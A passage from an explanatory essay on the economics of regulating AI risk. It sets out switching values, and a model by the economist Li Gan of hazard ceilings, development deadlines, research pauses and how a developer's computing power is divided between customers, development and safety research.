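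British officials use HM Treasury's *The Green Book*, whose current edition (2026) covers break-even tests under "Sensitivity analysis and switching values". A switching value is the level at which an uncertain input would change the recommendation, so the switching value for *p* in the worked example is 1.1 percent. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* adds that decisions should no longer rest on single figures such as the ratio of benefits to costs. A programme that narrowly fails a break-even test could therefore still go ahead.

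US agencies sometimes adopt rules for reasons they can't quantify. Sunstein (2024) describes how the Department of Transportation justified a rule to improve drivers' rear view. The department valued a life at about $9 million but argued that this might be too low for very young children, especially when the driver is the child's parent. It also mentioned easier parking and protecting disabled and old people, who have more trouble getting out of the way.

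In that case, the department knew roughly what the rule would do but was unsure how much to value it. With safety research, the uncertainty is mostly about what the research would do, rather than how much to value the result. Officials and parents can argue sensibly about whether preventing such a death is worth more than $9 million, but few people have any basis for judging whether a research programme lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 1 in 65,000.

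### A promise that holds whatever the productivity

Besides funding research on AI risk, a government can slow AI development so that the research has time to work. The economist Li Gan asks what a regulator who does this could promise without knowing how productive safety research is.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, starts from proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group suggests capping the existential risk that each leading AI company may create, for example at 1 percent a month. It also estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers stopped. Gan turns these into two promises:

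- a ceiling on the hazard, which is the rate per month at which a catastrophe would happen if it hasn't happened yet
- a deadline, under which no advance in AI arrives more than 12 months later than it otherwise would have

The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outdoes top human experts at almost any mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months. A single developer divides its computing power between customers (45 percent), research on stronger models (50 percent) and safety research (5 percent), and the total doubles every six months. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which lowers every later hazard:

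hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−*S*)

The hazard halves each time *S* rises by ln 2. The unknown is now safety productivity, the rate at which research adds to *S*, instead of *p*. The regulator doesn't assign probabilities to the possible values of this productivity. A promise counts as a guarantee only if the developer would keep it at every productivity the regulator can't rule out. This applies the caution of maxmin to a promise instead of a payment.

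### Turning two opinions into a monthly rate

Gan measures productivity relative to a fitted value, at which a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The fitted value comes from two judgments by the AI Futures Project, which Gan converts as follows:

1. At full speed, the group's example gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over the 18 months. That equals a total hazard of ln 4, or 1.386.
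2. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40 percent. That equals a total hazard of 0.511.
3. Gan treats this system as a 12-month pause at the very start, during which safety research continues at its usual share and computing power stands still. Waiting adds 0.018 to the total hazard, which leaves 0.493 for the period after the pause.
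4. Since 0.493 is 36 percent of 1.386, a year of research has to remove 64 percent of the later hazard, which works out at 8.3 percent a month.

The third step is Gan's own assumption, since assessors who cap a company's risk wouldn't necessarily make it pause. The result also depends heavily on the second judgment. If the system lowered the chance of catastrophe only to 60 percent, the same steps would give 3.6 percent a month.

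### Why some promises are impossible

The first result is the minimum productivity needed to keep both promises. Gan sets the hazard ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research must reduce the hazard by at least that factor, so *S* must reach the natural log of that ratio, 4.05.

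Research can only add to *S* so fast. In the model, half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, because the developer learns from watching its own products. The other half grows with the square root of the share spent on safety. Moving from 5 percent of computing power to all of it multiplies that share by 20, but it multiplies learning by only

0.5 + 0.5 × √20 = 2.74

At the fitted productivity, *S* then rises by 0.236 a month, and reaching 4.05 takes 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, made up of the 18 that development takes anyway and the 12 that the deadline allows. If research were half as productive, it would need 34 months. The lowest productivity that fits is

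17.2 / 30 = 0.57

of the fitted value. Below that, no policy can keep both promises, whatever order the developer does things in. Someone who got 3.6 percent a month from the fitting steps has a productivity of only about 0.43, so they should think the two promises incompatible.

The minimum changes if the regulator promises something different. These figures use the same calculation for other ceilings and delays:

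| Ceiling on the hazard (per month) | 6-month delay allowed | 12-month delay allowed | 24-month delay allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 0.0492 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Relaxing either promise helps. But if productivity could be arbitrarily close to zero, a regulator can't guarantee any ceiling below 2.82, the final model's own hazard. A maxmin funder was in the same position when *p* could be zero.

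The AI Futures Project's estimate of 75 percent is much higher than most. Gan finds that the minimum productivity stays at 0.57 with a lower estimate, but only because the ceiling falls in proportion. If full speed carried a 10 percent risk and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, a productivity of 0.21 would pass the same test.

### Learn first, then replay

The minimum of 0.57 is too optimistic to plan around because it assumes that all computing power goes to safety for 30 months, leaving none for development. Gan therefore looks for a policy that a developer could follow.

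For the first year, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research and makes no stronger models. It then follows the same development path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so work that would have taken half of its computing power takes an eighth. The other seven eighths go to safety research, which continues at 2.59 times the usual rate.

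The replay also has to allow for the danger of advancing to stronger models, which the minimum of 0.57 ignored. At the last step this doubles the hazard, so *S* has to reach 4.74 instead of 4.05. At the fitted productivity, where the usual rate is 0.0861 a month, the policy produces

0.0861 × (12 × 2.74 + 18 × 2.59) = 6.84

The policy therefore works if productivity is at least 0.69 (4.74/6.84) of the fitted value. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of that value, Gan has neither found a policy that works nor shown that none exists.

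At a research productivity of 0.69, learning first and then replaying leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan's hazard functions imply a risk of about 88 percent at full speed with the same productivity. The 75 percent figure for full speed assumes the higher, fitted productivity, so comparing it with the 8 percent slightly understates the benefit.

In exchange for the extra safety, customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The five-year loss is that small because computing power and quality grow so fast that most of the value comes in the last two and a half years. A government would find it hard to use the five-year figure to defend shutting down every AI product for two and a half years.

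Better evidence about productivity greatly reduces the value lost to meet the guarantee. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, the developer would need only 7.5 months of pure safety research. Afterward it could give 39 percent of its computing power to customers, 40 percent to safety and 21 percent to development. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of value over five years, though still about half of their services over the first two years. The chance of catastrophe would again be 8 percent.

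Research that measures productivity is therefore valuable even if it makes no AI system safer, much like the pilot study discussed earlier. But the evidence has to raise the lowest credible estimate of productivity. If a study doubled the best guess but a productivity of 0.5 remained possible, the regulator still could not promise anything.

The ceiling also doesn't guarantee a low total risk. A developer whose hazard stayed at 0.0492 for all 30 months would keep both promises and still have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The 8 percent figure depends on the particular policy, which keeps the hazard far below the ceiling most of the time. A regulator who cares about the total risk would do better to cap it directly.

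Gan also assumes that what researchers learn from early models still works on later ones. If half of that knowledge stopped being useful by the end of the period, this policy would need research productivity to be higher than the fitted value.

### Which delays need the least evidence?

A regulator who can't guarantee a ceiling may still want to know whether a pause would lower the risk. Gan derives a test for this. If a pause leaves the later development path unchanged, each month of it lowers the total hazard by about

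(knowledge gained in the month × hazard still to come) − hazard of standing still

At the start of the 18 months, the saving is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or 0.117. Because the first model is fairly safe to run and nearly all the danger lies ahead, the saving would still be positive if research added only 0.0017 to *S* each month, about 2 percent of the fitted productivity. By month 15.9, the models are so dangerous to run, and so little development remains, that a pause lowers the risk only if research is at least as productive as the fitted value.

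Someone who is very unsure whether safety research will succeed can therefore still support an early pause if reducing risk is the only aim. The test leaves out what customers lose and what rivals do during the pause, so it doesn't show that a pause is worthwhile.

Delaying a pause until there are better models to study could be wiser if those models make safety research more productive. Gan tries a case in which productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge becomes useless. A 12-month pause then works best at month 9.2, where it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 27 percent. Pausing at the start lowers it to 30 percent, so a regulator who paused too early would lose only 3 percentage points. Neither pause would keep the hazard under 0.0492, because afterward the developer goes back to spending 5 percent on safety.

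Slowing development without stopping it needs stronger evidence. One AI Futures Project proposal would reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. Gan's version leaves 7.7 percent for developing stronger models. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer spends longer running each dangerous model.

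### One rule chosen in advance

A regulator could also set a fixed division of computing power and accept whatever risk results. In a companion paper, Gan asks how much a regulator loses by choosing that division before knowing how safety research works.

The 13 possibilities for how the research works differ in how productive it is, how well knowledge carries over to stronger models, whether more computing power makes it faster, whether it also makes AI more capable, and whether danger continues after the final model arrives. The chosen division must meet the 12-month deadline in all 13 cases. It must also keep customers' losses within a set limit of 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Gan then applies minimax regret, choosing the division whose largest shortfall from an informed regulator's choice, across the 13 cases, is smallest.

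In the ten cases where safety research doesn't make AI more capable, the regret is small. The chance of catastrophe is at most 0.15 percentage points higher than if the regulator had known which case was true. The cost to customers doesn't depend on how well the research works, so the regulator knows in advance which divisions are affordable. Nearly the same affordable division is best whether the research works well or poorly.

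Regret is much larger when safety research makes AI more capable. Such spillovers speed up development, so customers wait less for better models and lose less overall. A regulator who knew about the spillovers would use the savings to do more safety research. A regulator who has to commit before knowing can't, because the same division would go over budget if there were no spillovers. When customers can immediately use the computing power freed when development ends, the worst regret is 5.9 percentage points.

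In that case, finding out whether spillovers exist would eliminate the regret, while finding out whether the research is weak would not reduce it. A regulator with a fixed budget should therefore want evidence about spillovers, while one who has promised a ceiling should want evidence about productivity.

This result covers only how to divide the computing power once the regulator has decided what customers should give up. That earlier decision depends more on whether safety research works than the division does. Gan also considers only divisions that stay constant, and none of the 13 cases includes research that is nearly useless. Risk can also be high when regret is small. If danger continues after the final model arrives, the chosen division leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe, and no other division available to the regulator would do much better.

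### From the model to a regulator's desk

Both papers are preprints that no journal has reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, then checked the output. A reader can repeat the reasoning behind the 0.57 minimum by hand. The risks of 8 and 99 percent come from simulations and depend on assumed hazard functions, so they deserve less confidence.

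The AI Futures Project's judgments affect nearly every number. Someone who rejects them can keep the method but will need their own figures for how dangerous the final model is and how fast research could make it safer. Those figures are at least as hard to defend as a value for *p*.

The model represents rivals only through the 12-month limit. A real rival might speed up after seeing the leader pause, or copy its safety research and slow down too. Gan also assumes that the developer obeys. To enforce a fixed division of computing power, an inspector would have to tell safety research from work on stronger models, and the two often overlap. Anthropic has estimated that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety, but Gan notes that the estimate came from rough labels covering a single week. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides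 for outside auditors but doesn't set any amount of computing power for safety.

A ceiling would be harder still to enforce, because someone would have to measure the monthly chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If one assessor estimates a company's hazard at 0.5 percent a month and another at 5 percent, the regulator has to choose between them before it can tell whether the company has broken a 1 percent limit.
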